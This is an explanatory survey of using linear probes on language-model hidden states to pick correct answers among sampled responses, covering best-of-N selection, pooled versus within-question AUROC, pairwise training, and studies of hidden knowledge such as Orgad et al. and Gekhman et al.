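# Probes on hidden states for picking correct responses among sampled answers

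## How a probe picks one answer out of many

Probe-based answer selection chooses among several answers that one language model, called the generator, has written to the same question. A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear formula, that uses the numbers the generator computes internally while processing an answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. The user receives the answer with the highest estimate. The generator's weights stay fixed.

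A probe has several answers to choose from because models usually generate text with some randomness. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each step it computes a score, called the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so it yields one answer per question. Sampling instead draws the next token at random, with probability proportional to exp(logit / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, YES and NO, and the difference between their logits, called the logit margin, is 2. The token with the higher logit is drawn 88% of the time at T = 1 and 98% of the time at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. One unlikely token early in a calculation can change everything after it, so repeated samples at a temperature near 1 often end in different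 results.

Suppose a generator gets a question right in one sample out of five. Ten independent samples then include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but picking one of the ten at random succeeds only 20% of the time. Best-of-N selection tries to do better than random choice by drawing N answers, scoring each one and returning the one with the highest score. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among N samples is called oracle accuracy, or pass@N, and no selector can exceed it.

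Other methods can also pick an answer, some with almost no extra computation. Majority vote, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. It works when wrong answers differ from one another and fails when the generator makes the same mistake most of the time. A reward model is a separately trained model, often a large one, that grades the text of the finished answer (a process reward model grades every step). Output probability scores an answer by the average probability the generator gave its tokens, on the assumption that a confident answer is more likely to be right. To get stated confidence, one asks the generator how sure it is and uses the reply as the score.

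### From hidden states to a score

Each layer of the generator produces one vector per token, called a hidden state and written h with one index for the layer and another for the token. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per hidden state, so a 500-token answer has 18,000 hidden states that a probe could read. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so the state at the last token of the question is identical for every sampled answer. As Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, a probe that reads only the prompt therefore cannot distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. The states don't need to be saved during generation, because running the prompt and the finished response through the model again reproduces them, as CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) note in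 *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*.

Building a probe starts with questions that have known solutions. The experimenter samples answers to them, marks each answer right or wrong against the key, and stores one hidden state per answer, always from the same layer and the same kind of token. The labels carry some noise, since faulty reasoning sometimes lands on the right result. Then comes an ordinary logistic regression:

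p(correct) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each dimension of the hidden state and b is a constant. CH-Wang and colleagues use the same form to flag individual hallucinated tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 2,561 parameters to learn, compared with roughly four billion in the generator.

Even 2,561 parameters are a lot to fit when examples are few. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had 444 programming tasks, fewer than the dimensions of the state, so a linear formula could fit almost any labelling of the training data. Di Cicco therefore rescaled each dimension, kept only the principal components that hold 95% of the variance, and penalised large weights. A cruder method skips the regression and uses the difference between the average state of the right answers and the average state of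 the wrong ones as w. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) got robust results this way from as few as 160 examples, and results with 2,560 examples matched those with the full set of 48,540.

Choosing the layer and the token by their test score would inflate the result. Orgad and colleagues choose the layer on separate validation data, while Di Cicco repeats the choice inside every training split and uses the test data only once. The choice of layer made little difference in Di Cicco's case, since the last eight layers differed by about half a point of AUROC (defined below). The token can matter more, and Orgad and colleagues found that it helps to read the hidden state at the tokens that spell out the final answer.

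All the answers to a question have to go in the same set, either training or test. If they are divided between the two, the probe can learn to recognise the question and repeat its usual label, and the test score then measures memory. This problem cannot arise with one answer per task, as Di Cicco had, but it arises by default with ten or thirty answers per question.

In a made-up example of the last step, the question is 17 × 24 and the correct answer is 408. The hidden states have two dimensions, and training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5.

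| Sample | Final answer | Hidden state h | w·h + b | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 398 | (0.6, 1.1) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 408 | (1.4, 0.3) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 398 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 418 | (0.2, 0.9) | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Best-of-4 selection returns sample 2, which is right, while majority vote returns 398, which is wrong. A weighted vote, which adds up the probe scores behind each distinct answer, also returns 398, because 0.40 + 0.62 is more than 0.88. The same scores can therefore give a right or a wrong result, depending on the selection rule. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which four samples share one wrong answer and score 1 each, and the only correct sample scores 2. The scores rank the samples perfectly, but the weighted vote picks the wrong answer by 4 to 2.

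### When a high AUROC is no use for selection

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Most papers compute AUROC over all answers in the test set at once, but selection compares only answers to the same question. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC over the whole test set and still rank the answers to each question no better than chance.

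Zhou and colleagues construct an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten get a score of one. Only one answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten get a score of zero. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 81 pairs and ties in 18, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question, every answer has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and using the scores to pick an answer is the same as choosing at random.

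Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this as an identity:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

where λ is the fraction of correct-wrong pairs that come from the same question. This fraction tends to be tiny. With 1,000 questions and five right and five wrong answers to each, there are 25 million correct-wrong pairs, and 25,000 of them, one in a thousand, share a question. Going from useless to perfect ranking within questions would then raise the pooled figure by 0.0005. When a study takes only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC carries no direct information about selection at all.

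A probe can reach a high AUROC just by detecting how difficult a question is. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer, to predict whether its greedy answer would be right. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 across six models, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the same probes reached only 0.50 to 0.60. A classifier that used only an embedding of the question text reached 0.76 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and beat the probe on five of the six models. The probe did better than that classifier on most of the other factual datasets, so it presumably also picks up something about the particular model. All of these scores are the same for every sampled answer to a question, so they cannot be used to choose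 among the answers.

Probes that read only the prompt can also predict success on code and mathematics. Di Cicco's probe predicts whether the first program will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, and the probe still reaches 0.842 after the linear effect of length is removed from the hidden states. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report values above 0.7 for several models on mathematics, though for GPT-OSS-20B the value fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as they gave the model more room to reason, even while its accuracy rose. They use the probes to send each question to the most promising model in a pool, and on the MATH benchmark of competition problems they match the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But a question-only probe can't choose between answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score,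 so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A probe that reads part of the answer can still have a high pooled AUROC without being able to tell right from wrong solutions to the same problem. Bulut had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generate 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A probe on the hidden states at the fourth generated token had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare, its AUROC was 0.496, which is about chance. Bulut also scored 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and got an AUROC of 0.873. These results are strong evidence that a pooled AUROC in the 0.8s proves little about whether a probe can pick the right answer to a problem. They don't show that probes fail on finished answers, because the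 model has barely started its solution by the fourth token, and Bulut's within-problem test stops at token 512 of long solutions.

Other scores share this weakness. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of output probability on five reasoning models, and every measure on every model separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. On GPT-OSS-20B, the measures were near chance at separating right from wrong answers. Some signals hold up better when difficulty is controlled for. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions by how many of three other models solved them and compares attempts only within a group. Stated confidence still averages an AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. This control is rougher than comparing answers to the same question, because it has only four difficulty levels and the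 attempts it compares can come from different questions.

Within-question AUROC is therefore the number to look for. Zhou and colleagues compute it for each question that has both right and wrong answers, then average over those questions. If the pool holds one correct and one wrong sample, the selector succeeds exactly when the correct one scores higher, with ties broken by a coin flip, so its accuracy equals its within-question AUROC. With more wrong samples, a correct one has to outscore all of them, and accuracy also depends on N.

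### Training on single answers or on pairs

The gap between the two kinds of AUROC also matters for training. The logistic regression above is pointwise, meaning it takes each answer separately and adjusts w and b to push p towards 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Assigning a lower p to answers to hard questions reduces the training loss a good deal, so the regression will put weight on whatever in the hidden state tracks difficulty.

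Pairwise training takes one correct answer and one wrong answer to the same question, with states h⁺ and h⁻, and minimises

−log σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻))

The subtraction cancels the constant b and any part of the hidden state that both answers share. If each state were the sum of a question part and an answer part, only the answer part would remain. In the multiplication example, the hidden states of the correct sample 2 and sample 3, the closest to it in score, differ by (0.5, −0.5). The weighted difference is 1.5, so the probe gives sample 2 an 82% chance of being the better answer.

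How much pairwise training helps depends on the data. A component shared equally by all answers to a question doesn't affect a pointwise probe's ranking, because it shifts every score by the same amount. But if the directions that track difficulty also vary from answer to answer for unrelated reasons, that variation can distort the ranking. Pairwise training removes the incentive to use such directions, but the number of training pairs depends on how many answers are right. With ten answers per question, five right answers give 25 pairs, a single right answer gives nine, and a question the generator always or never solves gives none. The resulting score also has no absolute meaning, so it can be used to rank four answers but not to judge whether all four are probably wrong. A pointwise probability can be used for that if it is accurate.

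A compromise is to subtract each question's average hidden state before fitting an ordinary probe. Bulut tried this as a follow-up on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at the fourth token, 0.556 at the thirty-second, and 0.52 to 0.54 at later tokens. So the hidden states contained a little information about the individual attempt that a probe trained in the usual way had missed. But no training objective can extract much of this information from a position where the states contain little of it.

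### Where the method came from

Scoring many answers and keeping the best one predates probing for correctness in chat models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem, labelled each by its final answer alone, and trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time they drew 100 solutions at temperature 0.7 and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once at temperature 0. They equate this gain with that from making the model about 30 times larger.

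They also found that best-of-N accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then declined, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the top few solutions helped. The verifier was a full language model with its own training run, so it would now be called a reward model. A probe keeps the same labelling scheme and selection rule but replaces this second model with one vector of weights.

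In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two scores. The first, P(True), is a form of self-judgement. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "True" as the score. Answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be correct than the average answer, especially for the 52-billion-parameter model. The second, P(IK) for "I know", is a question-only predictor. They sampled 30 answers per question and trained an added output to predict the share that were right, reaching an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the added output, so the result does not show what was readable in the original hidden states, although P(IK) is sometimes cited as an early probe.

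Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did leave the model frozen, and dispensed with labels too. They wrote each yes-no question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and normalised the two sets of hidden states separately so that the word itself would not give the game away. They then looked for a linear probe whose two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ were consistent and confident, by minimising

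[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix full of wrong answers lowered output accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

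Results like this led to the idea of hidden knowledge, which is information about correctness that can be read from the hidden states but goes beyond what the outputs express. A weakness of the label-free version is that many features of a text satisfy the two conditions, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) relays the objection that the most prominent one need not be knowledge. The sign of the probe is also arbitrary, and Burns and colleagues chose the labelling that scored better on the test set.

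Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell returned to training on labels in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on states from five layers of two models with 6.7 and 7 billion parameters. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not rely on vocabulary specific to one subject. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the classifier reached 71% accuracy, compared with 53% for asking the model with a few examples in the prompt.

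That classifier is now used to pick answers. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions by running the question through the model with each of the four options, scoring the hidden state at the final token, and picking the option with the highest score. The test supplies those options, and the probes of Burns and colleagues and of Azaria and Mitchell also judged statements that somebody had supplied. A model's own samples are probably harder to sort, since each was likely enough under the model to be generated. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were worse at judging their own samples than those of smaller models. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues tested a linear probe on frozen hidden states using a model's own samples, thirty per question.

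## Choosing among thirty sampled answers to one question

Orgad and colleagues used four open models, the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The base versions have only learned to continue text, and the instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions. The models answered in free text. Such responses often name the answer early and continue for another sentence or two, so a probe at the last token reads a hidden state from after the text has moved on to something else.

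### Reading the hidden state at the answer itself

The probes use the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the response is correct regardless of what follows them. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

Locating the short answer within a response takes a separate step. Simple rules are enough when a task has a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, the procedure first searches the response for the correct answer from the answer key. If that fails, Mistral-7B-instruct receives the question, the response and a few worked examples, and has up to five attempts to copy out the short answer. Orgad and colleagues dropped questions for which this produced no valid result. In a check on 1,000 TriviaQA examples, each model could extract the short answer from its own output 95% to 99% of the time, so a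 deployed system could do this step without the key. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) describes an alternative that trains the detector and the choice of tokens together.

For Mistral-7B-instruct, the probe's AUROC is fairly high right after the question, falls during the response, peaks at the exact answer tokens and recovers somewhat towards the end. On TriviaQA, it reaches 0.85 at the last exact answer token, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best method based on output probabilities, which scores a response by the lowest logit among its exact answer tokens, reaches 0.75.

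That 14-point gain from moving the probe is the largest among the four models on TriviaQA, where the other three gain one to five points. The gains are more consistent on Math and Winobias. On Math, a set of arithmetic word problems much easier than the MATH benchmark, the probe gains 13 to 18 points. On Winobias, where the model has to say which of two professions in a sentence a gendered pronoun refers to, it gains 7 to 32 points.

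All these figures are pooled AUROCs from one greedy answer per question, so they may partly reflect how hard each question is. On TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question reaches 0.76 and scores higher than the probe at the last token of the response.

### The selection test

To test whether the probe can choose among answers, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 per question at temperature 1. They chose 30 because the share of questions with at least one correct answer levelled off around there, and temperature 1 because lower temperatures generally gave less truthful answers. The probe scored each answer at its last exact answer token, and the highest-scoring answer became the final one. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of greedy decoding, a random pick from the 30, and majority vote.

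Each task had its own probe, and probes transferred poorly between tasks. Each probe was trained on one greedy answer per question, so it was never trained to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

The appendix gives overall accuracy, in percent:

| Task | Generator | Greedy | Random | Majority vote | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
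| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-instruct | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B-instruct | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Math | Mistral-7B | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| Math | Llama-3-8B | 30 | 47 | 62 | 70 |
| Math | Mistral-7B-instruct | 55 | 52 | 57 | 70 |
| Math | Llama-3-8B-instruct | 89 | 87 | 91 | 91 |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B | 69 | 58 | 62 | 83 |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | 73 | 61 | 66 | 84 |
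| Winobias | Mistral-7B-instruct | 77 | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B-instruct | 75 | 74 | 76 | 83 |

The probe beats the random pick in all twelve rows, so it carries some information about which answer to a given question is right. Against majority vote, it wins nine times, ties twice and loses once. Its average gain over majority vote is 12 points on Winobias and 8 on Math, but less than one point on TriviaQA. Orgad and colleagues write on their project page that the probe "slightly improves" accuracy on TriviaQA. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports similar results from a later experiment on factual questions. With 32 samples per question, the probe and majority vote each win some comparisons by small margins.

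Greedy decoding is a poor baseline for some of these rows. On Math, the base version of Mistral-7B gets 25% right with greedy decoding and 36% with a random sample, so about 11 points of the probe's 35-point lead over greedy decoding come from sampling alone. Majority vote is a fairer comparison because it uses the same 30 samples as the probe.

### Which questions the gains come from

The results are more striking when Orgad and colleagues group the questions by the pattern of answers in the 30 samples. They call a question mostly correct if at least half of the samples, but not all, are right. A question is consistently wrong if a single wrong answer makes up at least half of the samples. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. A question has two competing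 answers if a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times and their counts differ by at most five. When asked for the only letter that appears in no US state's name, the model gave the correct answer, Q, 15 times and X 15 times. Questions of the last type have more than ten distinct answers. When asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, the model named more than twenty people and gave the actual author, Frederick Forsyth, once.

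For Mistral-7B-instruct on TriviaQA, the accuracies in percent are:

| Type of question | Greedy | Random | Majority vote | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly correct | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Consistently wrong, correct answer appears | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, correct one appears | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |
| Many answers, correct one never appears | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
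| Refuses at least half the time | 6 | 6 | 0 | 28 |

The paper reports gains of 30 to 40 points in some categories, which matches the probe's lead over the random pick in the second, third and fourth rows. The text labels the many-answers case E1, which must be a slip for E2. The paper defines E1 as questions where the correct answer never appears among the samples, so no selector can gain anything there. The breakdown shows zero on E1 for every method that picks from the 30 samples. (Greedy decoding gets 1% because its answer isn't one of the 30.) The gain is in E2, where the correct answer appears at least once.

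Some of the results in this table follow from how the question types are defined. Majority vote scores zero on consistently wrong questions because, by definition, a wrong answer has the majority. The definitions also explain why it scores close to 100% on mostly correct questions. The probe scores ten points lower than majority vote on those questions, which offsets much of what it gains elsewhere. As a result, its leads of 18 to 53 points over majority vote in three categories shrink to four points overall.

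Even a random pick is too weak a baseline on the consistently wrong questions. Picking one of the 30 Welsh towns at random has a 1 in 30 chance of finding Blaenavon. A scorer that gave each distinct answer an arbitrary fixed score would find it half the time, because the number of copies would no longer matter. Winobias has two candidate professions per sentence, so such a scorer would get about 50% of the consistently wrong questions right, and the probe for Mistral-7B-instruct gets 54%, give or take seven points. The probe's scores are not arbitrary, since it also gets 89% on the mostly correct Winobias questions, where an arbitrary scorer would again get about half. Still, a jump from 15% to 53% on consistently wrong questions makes the probe look better at telling right from wrong than it is.

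Questions with two competing answers give cleaner evidence because both answers are common, so ignoring frequency brings little advantage. The probe still reaches 78% on these questions in TriviaQA. Probes on the other three models reach 54%, 60% and 66%, compared with 46% to 53% for majority vote. The probe on the base version of Mistral-7B is the weakest and also gains little on consistently wrong questions (27%, compared with 20% for a random pick).

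Orgad and colleagues offer selection as a diagnostic tool and say they don't propose it as a way to reduce errors, but their appendix recommends resampling and picking by probe score for consistently wrong questions. These questions are hard to recognise without the answer key, because a right answer can also appear 29 times among the thirty samples. The hidden states help only a little. A second set of probes, applied to the state of the greedy answer on TriviaQA, predicted the many-answers type with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the consistently wrong type with only 0.59 to 0.67 and the two-answer type with 0.61 to 0.68. The questions where probe selection would help most are therefore among the hardest to identify in advance.

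### Does the model encode the answer it fails to give?

Orgad and colleagues reason that if a model's outputs matched what it encodes internally, choosing answers with a probe would give about the same accuracy as ordinary decoding. Since the accuracies differ, they conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still generate a wrong one. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth.

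The probe scores an answer only after the model has written it, so the experiment shows only that the hidden state at a correct answer tends to differ from the state at a wrong one. It did not extract "Blaenavon" from a state in which the model was about to write "Caerleon". The result is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling it, and people, too, often recognise a name they couldn't have produced. The correct answer also appears more often among the samples than the Welsh example suggests. On the consistently wrong TriviaQA questions where it appears at all, a random pick from Mistral-7B-instruct's 30 samples is right 15% of the time, so the correct answer makes up four or five of them on average.

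Showing that the outputs fail to express this information would require comparing the probe with the best selector built from outputs. Majority vote uses only the frequency of each answer, and the selection test includes no selector based on output probability or on P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. This omission matters on TriviaQA, where the best output-probability score has an AUROC equal to or slightly above the probe's for the two base models. These are also the two models for which picking by probe brings no gain over majority vote. The test also lacks a text-only selector. In a small test with four samples per question, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a selector using only surface features such as length did about as well as a probe.

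The method for locating answer tokens could also leak the label. On open questions, a correct answer's position comes from matching the answer key, while a wrong answer's comes from the text Mistral-7B-instruct extracts. If answers in the key tend to be shorter than the extracted ones, or worded differently, the token the probe reads will differ systematically between right and wrong answers, and a probe can learn that difference. I suspect the effect is small because the models extract their own answers reliably, but running every response through the same extractor would have ruled it out.

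Another open question is what the signal consists of. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes at the exact answer tokens of twelve models. When they blocked attention from the key words of the question to all later tokens, the probe's estimate changed a lot for some answers and hardly at all for others. For the second group, the estimate also stayed about the same when they ran the answer through the model without the question. Answers fell into this group more often when the subject was obscure or the question was one the models tended to get wrong.

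An estimate that stays the same when the question is removed can't depend on whether Blaenavon is the right reply to that question. It may depend on how familiar the name is, or on how the model phrased the sentence around it. Luo and colleagues analyse error detection on single answers, so it is unclear how much of the selection gain comes from this answer-only signal. But they found the signal more often on questions where the model is unsure or wrong, and the gain comes mostly from those questions.

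*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) goes further and argues that hidden states reflect whether a model draws on stored knowledge, rather than truth itself. On this account, probes struggle when a wrong answer comes from the same recall process as a right one. Caerleon, another town in southeast Wales, looks like such an error. The lower score on questions the model consistently gets wrong (53%, compared with 78% on questions with two competing answers) fits this account. But the probe picked Blaenavon over 29 copies of Caerleon. On Math, the same model's probe also found the right answer to 82% of the consistently missed questions for which one appeared among the samples. Probes can therefore catch at least some errors that a model repeats.

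## Correct answers the model never writes in a thousand samples

The probe could pick out "Blaenavon" only because the correct answer appeared once among Mistral's thirty samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 samples per question and found that many correct answers still never appeared, including some that a probe would have ranked first. They also formally defined hidden knowledge and compared the probe with P(True), the self-judgement score that Orgad and colleagues left out of their selection test.

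### Knowledge as a share of correctly ordered pairs

The definition starts from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. A question about this fact has a set of correct answers, which are all the ways of writing "Paris", and a set of plausible wrong ones, which are the names of other cities. A scoring function S uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is

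K = share of correct-wrong pairs (a, w) for which S(a) > S(w)

The full definition averages K over every phrasing of the question, but the experiment used only one. K is nearly the same as within-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure instead of half a success. When K equals 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to S.

An external score may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, including the probability that it calls an answer correct when asked. An internal score may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

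Suppose a question has two correct candidates, c1 and c2, and three wrong ones, w1, w2 and w3. That makes six correct-wrong pairs.

| Score | Order, highest first | Pairs in the right order | K | Answer selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External | c1, w1, w2, w3, c2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | c1 (correct) |
| Internal | w1, c1, c2, w2, w3 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | w1 (wrong) |

The internal K is a third higher, so the internal score reveals hidden knowledge of this fact. But selecting the top-scoring answer works with the external score and fails with the internal one. Gekhman and colleagues use the same two orderings in their appendix to show that a higher K doesn't guarantee better selection. (They print the values as 3/10 and 4/10, but their definition gives 3/6 and 4/6.) They still want K to count every correct phrasing, because a model that checks other people's answers has to recognise all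 of them.

### A thousand answers to each question

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. They ask who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. The main experiment used the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 test questions per model. The models had no documents to consult, and the prompt told them to return only the answer.

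For each question, the experimenters collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They used another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to compare every answer with the answer key. Plain string matching would have missed at least 60% of the correct answers, because the models often word them differently from the key. In 64% of questions, the key's exact answer was not among the samples, so the experimenters added it by hand.

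They tested three external scores. The first is P(a|q), the product of the answer's token probabilities, and the second is that product adjusted for length. The third is P(True), here the probability that the model picks A when its only options are A (correct) and B (incorrect). Asking the model for a confidence number instead worked poorly in early trials.

The internal score is a logistic regression on the hidden state for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question contributes that correct answer and a wrong one sampled at temperature 2, so the probe can't use question difficulty as a shortcut. They reason that if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, its hidden states probably can't separate right from wrong answers, and the probe might learn to detect the lack of knowledge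 instead. They also kept the people and things in the training facts out of the test facts, so that the probe could not learn the test answers during training.

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its K was on average 57% higher than that of the best external score for Gemma, 48% higher for Mistral and 14% higher for Llama, or 40% higher overall. A 40% gap could mean a K of 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the best external score. P(True) was the best external score in every setting of the main experiment, and Llama's gap is small mostly because P(True) did well on that model. In a smaller run on Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

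A question about the Volvo B58 shows how the scores can disagree. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Correct? | P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
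| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By the probe's scores, Gemma meets the definition of perfect knowledge of this fact. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". K measures only the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the probe's scores indicate considerable doubt. The table also shows "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied on P(True), which counts fully against P(True). If rounding produces many such ties among answers rated close to 1, K will understate what P(True) can distinguish.

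*LUMOS* finds a similar kind of gap in OLMo 2, a model family with public training data. For rare facts that appear in that data, a linear probe reaches 84% and the models' outputs reach 54%, and the gap narrows in larger models. The two percentages come from different kinds of measurement, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps in K, but they make it harder to argue that the facts were absent from training.

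### Ranked first, but never sampled

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates, the probe scored it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where sampling had failed. "Volvo Buses" was missing from Gemma's 1,000 samples, though the shorter "Volvo" appeared. The share falls from 9% to 7.2% of all questions if we count only those where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

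Luck can't explain much of this. The three models produced about 315,000 candidate answers to roughly 1,400 questions about spouses, or more than 200 per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the correct one first.

An answer with probability p is missing from all 1,000 samples with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 37% if p is one in a thousand and 90% if p is one in ten thousand. More sampling would eventually produce some of the missing answers, but the returns diminish quickly. When Mistral answered questions about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer and make other plausible answers too unlikely to be sampled.

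A missing answer limits every method that selects among samples. The appendix gives a formula for the chance that the top-scoring sample is correct when each of N samples is correct with probability p:

P(success) = Σᵢ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ × [1 − (1 − Kᴺ⁻ⁱ)ⁱ]

The sum runs over i, the number of correct samples. The part before the brackets is the chance of drawing exactly i correct samples, and the part inside is the chance that at least one of them outranks all the wrong ones. With K = 1, the part inside is 1 whenever a correct sample exists, and the sum becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is pass@N. If p is one in ten thousand, even a perfect selector with 1,000 samples succeeds less than 10% of the time.

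For K below 1, the formula underestimates the chance of success because it treats every comparison as independent. With one correct sample, 999 wrong ones and a K of 0.99, it gives a chance of about 0.004%. Real samples repeat the same answers many times, and a correct answer that beats one wrong answer is more likely to beat the next.

The judge could inflate the number of answers that seem known but unreachable by marking correct answers wrong. A human check of 540 answers that the judge had marked wrong found no mistakes, but there were over 311,000 such answers to the spouse questions alone. If 0.3% of them were actually correct, a check of that size would still find no mistakes about one time in five, and the judge would have missed more than 900 correct answers, compared with about 3,400 it recognised. The models may therefore have written some of the answers that count as missing.

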